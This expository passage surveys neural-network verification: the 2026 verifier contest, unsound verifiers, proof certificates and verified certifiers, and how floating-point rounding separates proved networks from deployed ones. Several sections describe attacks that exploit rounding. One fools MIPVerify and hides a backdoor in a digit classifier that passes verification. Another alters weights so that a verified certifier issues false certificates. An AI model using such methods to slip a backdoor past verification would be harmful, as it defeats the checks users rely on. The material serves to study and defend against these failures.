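α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It also solved all 245 instances in the extended track. Vibecheck, in second place, is largely the work of an AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

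Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows how much splitting adds. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. On the 186 ACAS Xu problems, it proved 54 properties, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 139 and refuted the other 47. In 2017, some of these problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

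The figure of 94% needs some care. Nearly a third of the instances concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, although for three of them it removed instances that basic CROWN methods could already prove. More importantly, solving an instance often means showing that the network fails its specification. These are α,β-CROWN's results on a few of the benchmarks:

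| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers, including the chatbot question filter | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

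The text classifiers failed on 61% of their boxes, even though their designers had trained them on those boxes. No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. The verifiers worked correctly in these cases, and the fault was in the networks.

### Wrong answers

Two of the top three verifiers had no penalised answers. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of soundness because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can reject a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample, or if they know the answer from the way they built the problem. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, looks for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none violates it. Its developer says this method is unsound, yet SobolBox declared 204 properties true without penalty and received only two penalties altogether.

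The vision transformer benchmark has a similar problem. A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. But its designers had removed nearly all the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "true" would probably have scored just as well. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The contest results can't establish whether ACT's 200 proofs are genuine.

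One benchmark tests for unsoundness by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight. The verifier Agate received 955 penalties after a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported, so penalties don't always mean false proofs. In the long term, the organisers aim to require certificates for claimed proofs, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

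### The change since 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 regular instances. The increase to 3,164 is not a measure of progress, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in the same year. The organisers have suggested keeping some benchmarks fixed for that purpose. The winning approach has not changed, and Kaulen and colleagues had already observed that the best verifiers were converging on it.

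The rest of the ranking changed more. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, behind PyRAT and an AI-written newcomer. Counts of wrong answers are hard to compare because they depend on the rules. In 2025 SobolBox had 55 wrong answers if a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly, but 437 if the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences.

### How far this is from a language model

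The largest network in the contest is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern image changes ranging from a single altered pixel to small changes across the whole image. Leading AI companies no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

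The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some networks in the contest have 67 million parameters but just two inputs, and several verifiers solved every instance of that benchmark. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the vision transformer instances. The comparison with VGG-16 therefore probably understates how much harder it would be to verify a language model, which is a far larger transformer.

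Part of the reason is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head determines how much weight one token gives another by multiplying a query vector, computed from the first token, by a key vector, computed from the second. If the input can vary, so can both vectors. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if each can vary within a box. With the query fixed, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case. Ataei also tested a method on every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN. Errors of that size would grow from layer to layer, since a loose bound on one layer widens the range of inputs to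 the next.

Researchers have verified parts of language models. They often interpret a layer of such a model through a simpler network trained to imitate it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound how far the imitation can differ from the original layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They studied GPT-2 and four open models of one to two billion parameters, checking one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, they used a region around values observed there instead of carrying bounds forward from the input, so the results don't together form a proof about the whole model.

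A faster verifier might only show that the network lacks the desired property. In the same experiments, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21% of the time, so a specification that forbade such changes would often be false.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training penalises a network for its error on each example. Certified training also bounds the network's outputs for all inputs near the example, and penalises the worst output those bounds allow. The network then learns weights for which bounds that take little compute are fairly tight.

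Ladner and Althoff similarly retrained a network that imitates one layer of GPT-2, and the largest difference from the original layer that they could not rule out fell by about 90%.

Certified training makes image classifiers less accurate. One contest benchmark uses networks trained with a recent certified method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network labels over 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A standard-sized network trained against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel labeled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove local robustness for 66.0%. When the training and the proofs covered changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Few people would accept such a large loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector in exchange for a guarantee against faint noise.

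Robustness can't necessarily be proved for more images when a network is bigger. A wider version of the first network labelled more images correctly (85.4%), but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60.3%. It reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14%, so the wider network may be more robust than the first even though α,β-CROWN couldn't prove it.

How hard a property is to prove depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The small network from the start of this section can compute its output as

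y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂)

For every x from −1 to 1, this gives the same y as before. But a ReLU is never negative, so even the method that needs the least computation is now enough to prove that y ≤ 1. Rewriting can instead make a network harder to verify. A tool called Relusplitter, which supplied another of the contest's benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons.

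In theory, a network can be verifiable without being less accurate. A classic result shows that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theorems that extend this result to networks whose behaviour can be verified with simple interval bounds. However, the known construction probably needs a network of exponential size.

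## Turning a verifier's answer into a machine-checked theorem

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. When the verifier reports that a specification holds, there is usually nothing to check, so the user has to trust the verifier. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and most of them calculate with rounded numbers. For a theorem in Lean, the user has to trust a much smaller program, the kernel.

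### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the common 64-bit format. A program that computes 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gets 0, because the first sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 2020, it gets the correct answer, 2020. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited this kind of rounding error to make MIPVerify give wrong answers. MIPVerify is a complete verifier that turns each specification into an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver.

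Their network sorts a number between 0 and 1 into one of two classes. For some inputs, one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is an enormous number. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, after ω and −ω have cancelled, and gets 1, which puts those inputs in the second class. The solvers MIPVerify uses lost the 1 to rounding, so it reported that every input belonged to the first class. It made this mistake with all three solvers the researchers tried, on 500 versions of the network and 17 values of ω.

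A weight that large looks suspicious, so they also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in nearly every case. They then showed how to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor activates when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, and the altered classifier passes verification exactly as the original does.

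Verifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. For the 2025 verifier contest, the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed a version of the benchmark in which every specification is false, as Kaulen and colleagues explain.

Even a short program can be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in an earlier robustness certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. In one place, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. If the length is tiny, the addition makes the network look less sensitive than it is. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those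 in the next, which hardly affects the network's real sensitivity. The certifier then reported that the classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another flaw made it certify any output in which all the classes had equal scores, although a label is least stable when scores are tied.

Proving a whole verifier correct would prevent such mistakes, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this "commonly intractable". One alternative is for the verifier to output a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Another is to replace the verifier with a certifier simple enough to prove correct.

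### What a certificate contains

In the earlier example, the network is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, and the specification is y ≥ 0. A verifier can prove the specification by putting a line of slope 1/2 below each ReLU. The certificate lists the range of each neuron's input, here −1 to 1, and the two slopes.

The checker recomputes the ranges from the weights and confirms that each slope is between 0 and 1, since any such line never rises above ReLU. It then adds the two lines, x/2 and −x/2, and gets 0, so y ≥ 0. None of this depends on how the verifier found the slopes. The checker would reject a certificate with slopes of 1 and 0, because those prove only y ≥ x.

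If the verifier split the problem into cases, the certificate is a tree. At each branching point, the checker confirms that the certificate covers both the active and the inactive case of some neuron. Each leaf then needs its own proof that the case contains no counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, illustrate this with a network of two neurons:

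f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = ReLU(−2f₁)

The input x₁ is between 2 and 3, x₂ is between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

- If the first neuron is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1, a contradiction.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, which is outside the forbidden range.
- If both are active, call their inputs b₁ and b₂. Then x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0 and b₁ − f₁ = 0.

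For the last leaf, the certificate supplies the multipliers −2, 1 and −2. Multiplying the three equations by these numbers and adding them gives

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0

Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It cannot be 0, so this case is impossible too. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear equations with limits on their variables have no solution. Finding them may take a long computation, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison.

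Verifiers also deduce tighter limits as they run, and some of these deductions use the ReLU rule rather than a sum of equations. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, so is its input. The certificate records such a step as a lemma. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that a lemma contains the starting limit and the new limit derived from it. The checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a fixed list of rules.

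### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues extended the constraint-solving verifier Marabou to produce certificates and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported that 113 of 180 specifications held. The certificates for those 113 had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each on average. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the original problem.

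The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 of the 113 certificates. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none contained a counterexample. So Marabou's answers were right, but some of its reasoning was wrong, probably because of rounding, and only the certificates revealed this. The certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) noted that certificates still worked with only some of the verifier's features.

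The checker was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it too could make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement called Imarabou. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so its users can write a checker that calculates exactly and prove it sound in the same system.

Certificate size is a harder problem, because a certificate grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. Probably no method can keep certificates short in every case. If every true specification had a reasonably short certificate that a computer could check quickly, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

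### TorchLean

A certificate is worthless if it covers a different network from the one in use, and this mistake is easy to make. Engineers usually train a network in the PyTorch library, export it to a file, and give the file to a verifier, which interprets it in its own way. If the export changes how a layer treats the edges of an image, for instance, the verifier's proof could be correct but not apply to the network in use.

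*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this gap by defining the network inside Lean. The user writes the network in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean translates it into a graph whose nodes are basic operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or applying ReLU. Each operation has one mathematical definition in Lean. The code that runs the network, the code that computes bounds and the code that checks certificates all refer to the same graph, so a bound computed for a node applies to the value that the graph assigns to that node.

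A certificate in TorchLean lists a range for every node, and it can also list linear bounds, slopes, and which neurons are active or inactive. The checker goes through the graph in order and recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes that feed into it. A bound in the certificate may be looser than the recomputed one, but not tighter. The external program that searched for the certificate can be arbitrarily complicated, because the checker does not rely on it.

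George and colleagues distinguish what they have proved, what a Lean program checks, and what they assume. They proved that interval bounds always contain the true values for networks built from a supported set of operations. For linear bounds like CROWN's, they have proofs for only some of the operations. They also proved that translating a program into the graph preserves its meaning for a restricted class of programs, and that TorchLean correctly computes the derivatives used in training under stated conditions.

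The assumptions concern everything outside Lean. Code for graphics processors is not verified, and neither is the processor's floating-point arithmetic. For problems in the verifier contest's format, a Python script converts the files into a form Lean can read, so a mistake in the script would again lead to a result about the wrong network. Because these assumptions are stated, a reviewer knows where to look for errors, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

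For speed, the contest problems were run with Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel cannot check this arithmetic, because outside code performs it. A "safe" answer from these runs is therefore the output of a program written in Lean, which is a weaker guarantee than a theorem the kernel has accepted.

The results are modest so far. On 30 contest problems about digit classifiers, TorchLean's interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved six. An external program with better bounds reported proving 13, but those would count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker accepted their certificates. On a much simpler classifier, with no hidden layer and 8-by-8-pixel input images, the checker certified 318 of 360 test images, averaging 0.03 milliseconds each.

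### A certifier with its own proof

Tobler and colleagues chose a method simple enough to verify completely. Suppose a classifier gives an image's winning class a score of 7 and the runner-up a score of 5. The difference, 2, is called the margin, and the label can change only if the margin falls to zero or below. Suppose also that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. Within a distance ε of the image, the margin can then fall by at most L × ε, so the certifier accepts the image if

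margin > L × ε

With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so it stays at 0.5 or more and the certifier accepts. With ε = 0.5, the margin could fall by as much as 2.5, so the certifier refuses. A refusal means only that this method cannot rule out a nearby image with a different label; such an image may not exist. With more than two classes, the certifier compares the winner with every other class, using a separate L for each pair.

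Distance here is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. A limit of 0.3 on this distance is much stricter than the limit of 0.3 per pixel in the earlier example, because it allows a change of 0.3 in one pixel alone, or of about 0.01 in every pixel of a 28 by 28 image.

### Bounding L from above

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. The certifier is sound only if it never underestimates L. For each layer before the last, it finds the most that the weight matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs, called the matrix's operator norm. ReLU never increases a distance, so the certifier can ignore it. The product of these norms limits how much those layers together can stretch a distance. In the last layer, the difference between two scores depends on the difference between two rows of weights, so the certifier multiplies the product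 by the length of that difference to get its bound on L.

A computer can only approximate an operator norm. The usual method, power iteration, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a value of L that is too small and certificates that may be false. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries and is never less than the operator norm. For example, the matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches distances by at most 4, so its operator norm is 4. Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose gives a matrix with 9 and 16 on the diagonal, whose operator norm is 16, the square of the original. The square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is about 4.28, a tighter bound on the original operator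 norm. Repeating the step gives 4.05 and then 4.002, which are closer to 4 but still above it.

Even when the bound on each layer's norm is very tight, the product of the bounds can be far too large. For example, the output of the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never changes by more than its input does, so the best possible constant is 1. But the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and adding the two neurons can stretch them by another √2. The product is 2 because it allows for both neurons being active together, which never happens. If y were a margin, the certifier would accept only half the safe radius.

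Developers can limit this loss by training a network to keep L small. Tobler and colleagues used networks trained in this way:

| Images | Hidden neurons | ε | Time to bound L | Labelled correctly | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% |
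| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% |

On the MNIST digits, the method certifies nearly every robust image. Attacks changed the label of about 2.5% of the images, so at most 1.72% were robust but not certified. On CIFAR-10, the network's own labeling errors are the bigger problem. The certifier supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the one in the table labels only 57.7% of the photographs correctly. With more advanced designs, 78.1% of the photographs are both correctly labeled and certified at the same ε, but nobody has verified the certifiers used.

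### Cost, size and trust

Marabou has to search again for every specification, and each new proof needs a new certificate. Tobler's certifier does its long calculation only once per network, then takes about 8 milliseconds per image, whatever the network's size. It also handles larger networks. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.8 million weights, roughly 140 times the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, but far fewer than the 138 million in the largest network on which α,β-CROWN has proved properties.

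In return, Marabou can handle many more kinds of specification. The margin check proves only that a label stays the same near one input, and was not designed to show, for example, that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" across a range of encounters.

Both approaches require trusting more than a small kernel. Imarabou requires trust in Imandra and in the translation of the network into equations. Tobler and colleagues wrote and verified their certifier in Dafny, a language whose proofs depend on an automatic solver rather than on a kernel like Lean's. They also took three standard mathematical facts as axioms, including that the Frobenius norm is never less than the operator norm. Those facts are not in doubt, so a mistake is more likely in the solver or in Dafny's compiler.

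Most of the 19 hours for CIFAR-10 went on exact arithmetic with fractions. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) instead runs Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster. He proved in Rocq that the result is never too small. However, the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a proof, so it could contain programming mistakes like those in Leino's certifier.

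The balance may change as proofs get easier to write. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, but that figure comes from work published in 2014. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself. If AI can do most of the proving, verifying a much larger part of a tool like Marabou might become practical.

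### What the theorem states

The theorem for Tobler's certifier is roughly as follows. Suppose the program accepts a list of scores for a given ε and table of constants L. If a network N outputs those scores on an input v, and L is valid for N, then N gives every input within ε of v the same label as v. A second theorem guarantees that the constants the program computes are valid.

Local robustness does not require the label to be correct. About 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs got a wrong label that provably stays wrong under any sufficiently small change to the image.

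A Marabou certificate proves that no real numbers satisfy a particular list of equations, limits and ReLU constraints. In TorchLean, a completed proof establishes a property of the function that a graph defines. Users can choose which arithmetic the graph uses, including a model of 32-bit floating point, but the main theorems about bounds use real numbers.

These proofs are usually about the theoretical network, the function on real numbers that the weights define. In Dafny, N is a list of matrices with exact entries, and N(v) is the exact result of multiplying them out. But the program that labels photographs rounds after nearly every operation, and Murray found that this rounding can make even Tobler's verified certifier issue false certificates.

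## The proved network and the network that runs

Rounding can make a verifier give a wrong result, and it also changes what the network computes. The output of the deployed network, the program that runs, depends on details that the theoretical network does not specify, such as the order in which numbers are added.

In 64-bit floating point, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can be 0 or 1 depending on the order of operations, as in the earlier example with 10²⁰. Just above 2⁵³ the format can represent only even numbers, so a program that works from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and ends with 0. The result also depends on the number of bits. With 2²⁴ in place of 2⁵³, the left-to-right sum is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

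Much smaller errors can make a running network violate a proved property. The function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU, always increases with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the output of a 32-bit program for SoftSign can decrease as x increases. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 it rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, and the result falls to 0.93749994. Similarly, a network might be proved never to raise its estimate of an aircraft component's life when sensor readings rise, but rounding could make it do so when it runs.

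### Other ways the two networks differ

Verifiers usually read an exported file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. George and colleagues point out that some export tools record the operations of a single run, so they can miss a branch that other inputs would take. Even a perfect export leaves some doubt about what the file means. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what each file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a safety-related part of the format but has announced no release date.

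The software that runs the file may then alter it. To save time, it can fuse two layers into one, or choose among several algorithms for the same operation. The different versions would give the same results in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. Developers also often replace 32-bit weights with 16-bit or 8-bit ones after training, and a proof about the original weights doesn't cover the new ones.

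Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among many threads and then combine the partial sums. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, explain that the split can depend on how many requests the GPU processes together, so one user's result can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A driver update can also change the order of a sum, even when the program stays the same. The paper cites measurements on a language model with 7 billion parameters, running in a 16-bit format, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the number of requests processed together and the number and generation of GPUs.

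A preprocessing program may, for example, resize a photograph and divide each brightness value by 255 before passing it to the network. If the deployed program omits the division, the network receives inputs far outside the range that the proof covers.

In ordinary use, the numerical differences are often harmless. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran one small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with two different sets of low-level routines. The outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, agreeing on average in only the first 15 of 23 binary digits, but no label changed. They also found that one installation ran a different set of routines from the one they had requested, without reporting the change, so an engineer can be wrong about which program is running. Earlier work that they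 cite, on desktop and server processors, found that a single network produced up to 26 different sets of outputs across 75 platforms.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the theoretical network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. A theoretically sound verifier can be practically unsound, even if it makes no rounding errors of its own.

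A verifier that uses interval arithmetic can miss a program's output if the two do the same sum in different orders. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper bound for each sum, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, working from left to right, it first gets the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and then the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers a program might give, 0 and 1. If the verifier subtracts first, it never needs to round, and its interval contains only 1. That is correct for the theoretical network, but it misses the 0 that a program working from left to right would produce.

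Szász and colleagues prove that whenever the deployed network may add numbers in any order, some input and some order can produce an output outside the verifier's interval. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the worst case, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Methods that use linear bounds, such as CROWN, have the same weakness because they evaluate their final formulas with interval arithmetic. But if the deployed network always adds in one known order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, the verifier's intervals are practically sound.

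To test real verifiers, researchers built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One of these labelled 98% of test images correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one at a time. The researchers ran eight verifiers on four such networks, one sensitive to numerical precision and three to the order in which numbers are added. A verifier passed only if it certified none of 100 test images.

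All eight verifiers passed the easiest order test but failed the hardest one and the precision test. The eight include β-CROWN, on which the contest winner α,β-CROWN builds. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two verifiers based on them passed the remaining test, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hardest order test is the least worrying in practice, because its network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried. The other networks misclassified almost everything in at least one environment.

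These failures differ from the one that Zombori and colleagues exploited in MIPVerify, where the verifier's own arithmetic lost a number. Here a verifier could calculate perfectly and still fail, because it would be analysing something other than the program that runs. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the contest's specification language, at least requires specification writers to state which arithmetic they mean, either by naming a number format, such as 32-bit floating point, or by writing `real`. Roy and colleagues explain that choosing `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding and means accepting that its answer may not hold for the running program.

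### False certificates from a verified certifier

Tobler's verified certifier overestimates L, the limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change. Murray tested whether this overestimate is large enough to cover rounding errors in the network, running the three networks from the original evaluation in 32-bit arithmetic.

He first searched close to the boundaries between classes, where rounding is most likely to change a label. For each network he collected 30 pairs of inputs that the running program labelled differently, although the certifier had guaranteed the same label. The distances between paired inputs ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but they depended on the number format and reached almost 0.01 in 16-bit arithmetic. So the certificates were false, but at distances too small to matter in practice.

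He then searched at the standard distances, such as 0.3 for the MNIST digits, and found no false certificates. This time he started from ordinary test images and allowed only pixel values that a normal image file can contain. To refute a certificate at such a distance, the rounding errors would have to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which the certifier overestimates how far the margin can fall. Rounding errors in networks trained in the ordinary way are far too small for that. The failed search suggests, but does not prove, that the original certificates are reliable for practical purposes.

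In the last experiment, Murray assumed that an attacker can choose the weights. He altered each network so that very large values leave the last hidden layer and then cancel at the output. With real numbers, the change has almost no effect, and L stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values produce large rounding errors that don't cancel. The gap between the theoretical and the deployed MNIST network grew about a millionfold.

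The altered MNIST network labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the standard distance that the program labelled differently. On Fashion MNIST he refuted 204 certificates, or 2.5%, and on CIFAR-10 he refuted 370, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, since his search can miss counterexamples.

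### The repaired certifier

Using a larger L would not solve the problem. Any L allows almost no change between two nearly identical inputs, but rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount, however close they are. Murray therefore keeps L for the theoretical network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding. His certifier accepts an image only if, for every competing class,

margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

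The margin here is the one the program computes for the image, and E₁ bounds how far it can be from the exact margin. L × ε bounds how far the exact margin can fall between this image and any other within distance ε. E₂ bounds the effect of rounding at any such image. In the earlier example, a margin of 2 with L = 5 and ε = 0.3 left 0.5 to spare, so the certifier would now accept the image only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5.

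The certifier finds these allowances by working through the network from the first layer. Each layer can stretch the error it receives, and also adds rounding errors of its own:

error after the layer ≤ a × error before it + b

The factor a is slightly larger than the layer's operator norm. The term b grows with the number of products in each sum and with the size of the values. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold, since the error bounds would not apply beyond that.

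The bound on a sum's rounding error holds for any order of addition, so in principle the repair also handles the reordering that made the verifiers fail in Szász's tests. The repaired verifier rejected every counterexample that Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances.

Some certificates that were probably harmless are lost as well. Here is the share of test inputs certified for six networks, two of which read handwritten characters (EMNIST) and one of which classifies particle collisions (HIGGS):

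| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measured how far the 32-bit values differed from the 64-bit ones. This measurement, plus a small proved allowance for 64-bit rounding, replaces part of the worst-case bound.

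CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because its inputs are large compared with ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the input. A typical CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector, is about 200 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses little more than one percentage point.

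The number format matters even more. Allowing for rounding loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. Each neuron in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds up 3,072 products, and with 16-bit rounding the bounds become so loose that the certifier will not run. This seriously limits the method, because large AI models commonly run in 16 bits or fewer.

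Allowing for rounding is hard for other methods too. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that allows for rounding in networks of similar size. On four of five image data sets, ERAN's 32-bit mode verified at most 0.02% of the images as both robust and correctly labelled.

The Python program that does the certifying is unproved, and other assumptions also remain. The Rocq proof takes standard facts about matrix norms as axioms and covers only one order of addition, although the textbook result behind it covers all of them. The proof also assumes that the hardware handles very small numbers in the standard way. TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic and has no supported way to turn this off. Murray extended his theory to cover that case, but only on paper, and he ran his own networks without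 TensorFlow. The theory does not yet cover fused operations, specialised AI chips or functions such as the sigmoid, whose own computation involves rounding.

### Accident and attack

How much the gap matters depends on who chose the weights. A company that trains its own classifier and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic can reasonably treat rounding as a minor risk, since a badly chosen specification is much more likely to cause it harm. It can't reasonably treat rounding as a minor risk in a network it downloaded from a stranger.

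This weakens one of the main attractions of a proof, which is that the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced the system. A real-number certificate still requires that trust because the certifier can't distinguish Murray's original networks from the altered ones, which have the same L and nearly the same margins. Testing doesn't reliably expose the difference either, because the altered networks are almost as accurate as the originals. Szász's networks are even harder to catch by testing, since they can behave perfectly on the tester's computer and fail on the customer's.

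An attacker who controls only the input has less power. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra cite experiments in which specially made images received different labels on different processors. Such images must lie extremely close to a boundary between classes, so a certifier would normally fail to certify them at any useful distance.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and fixed orders

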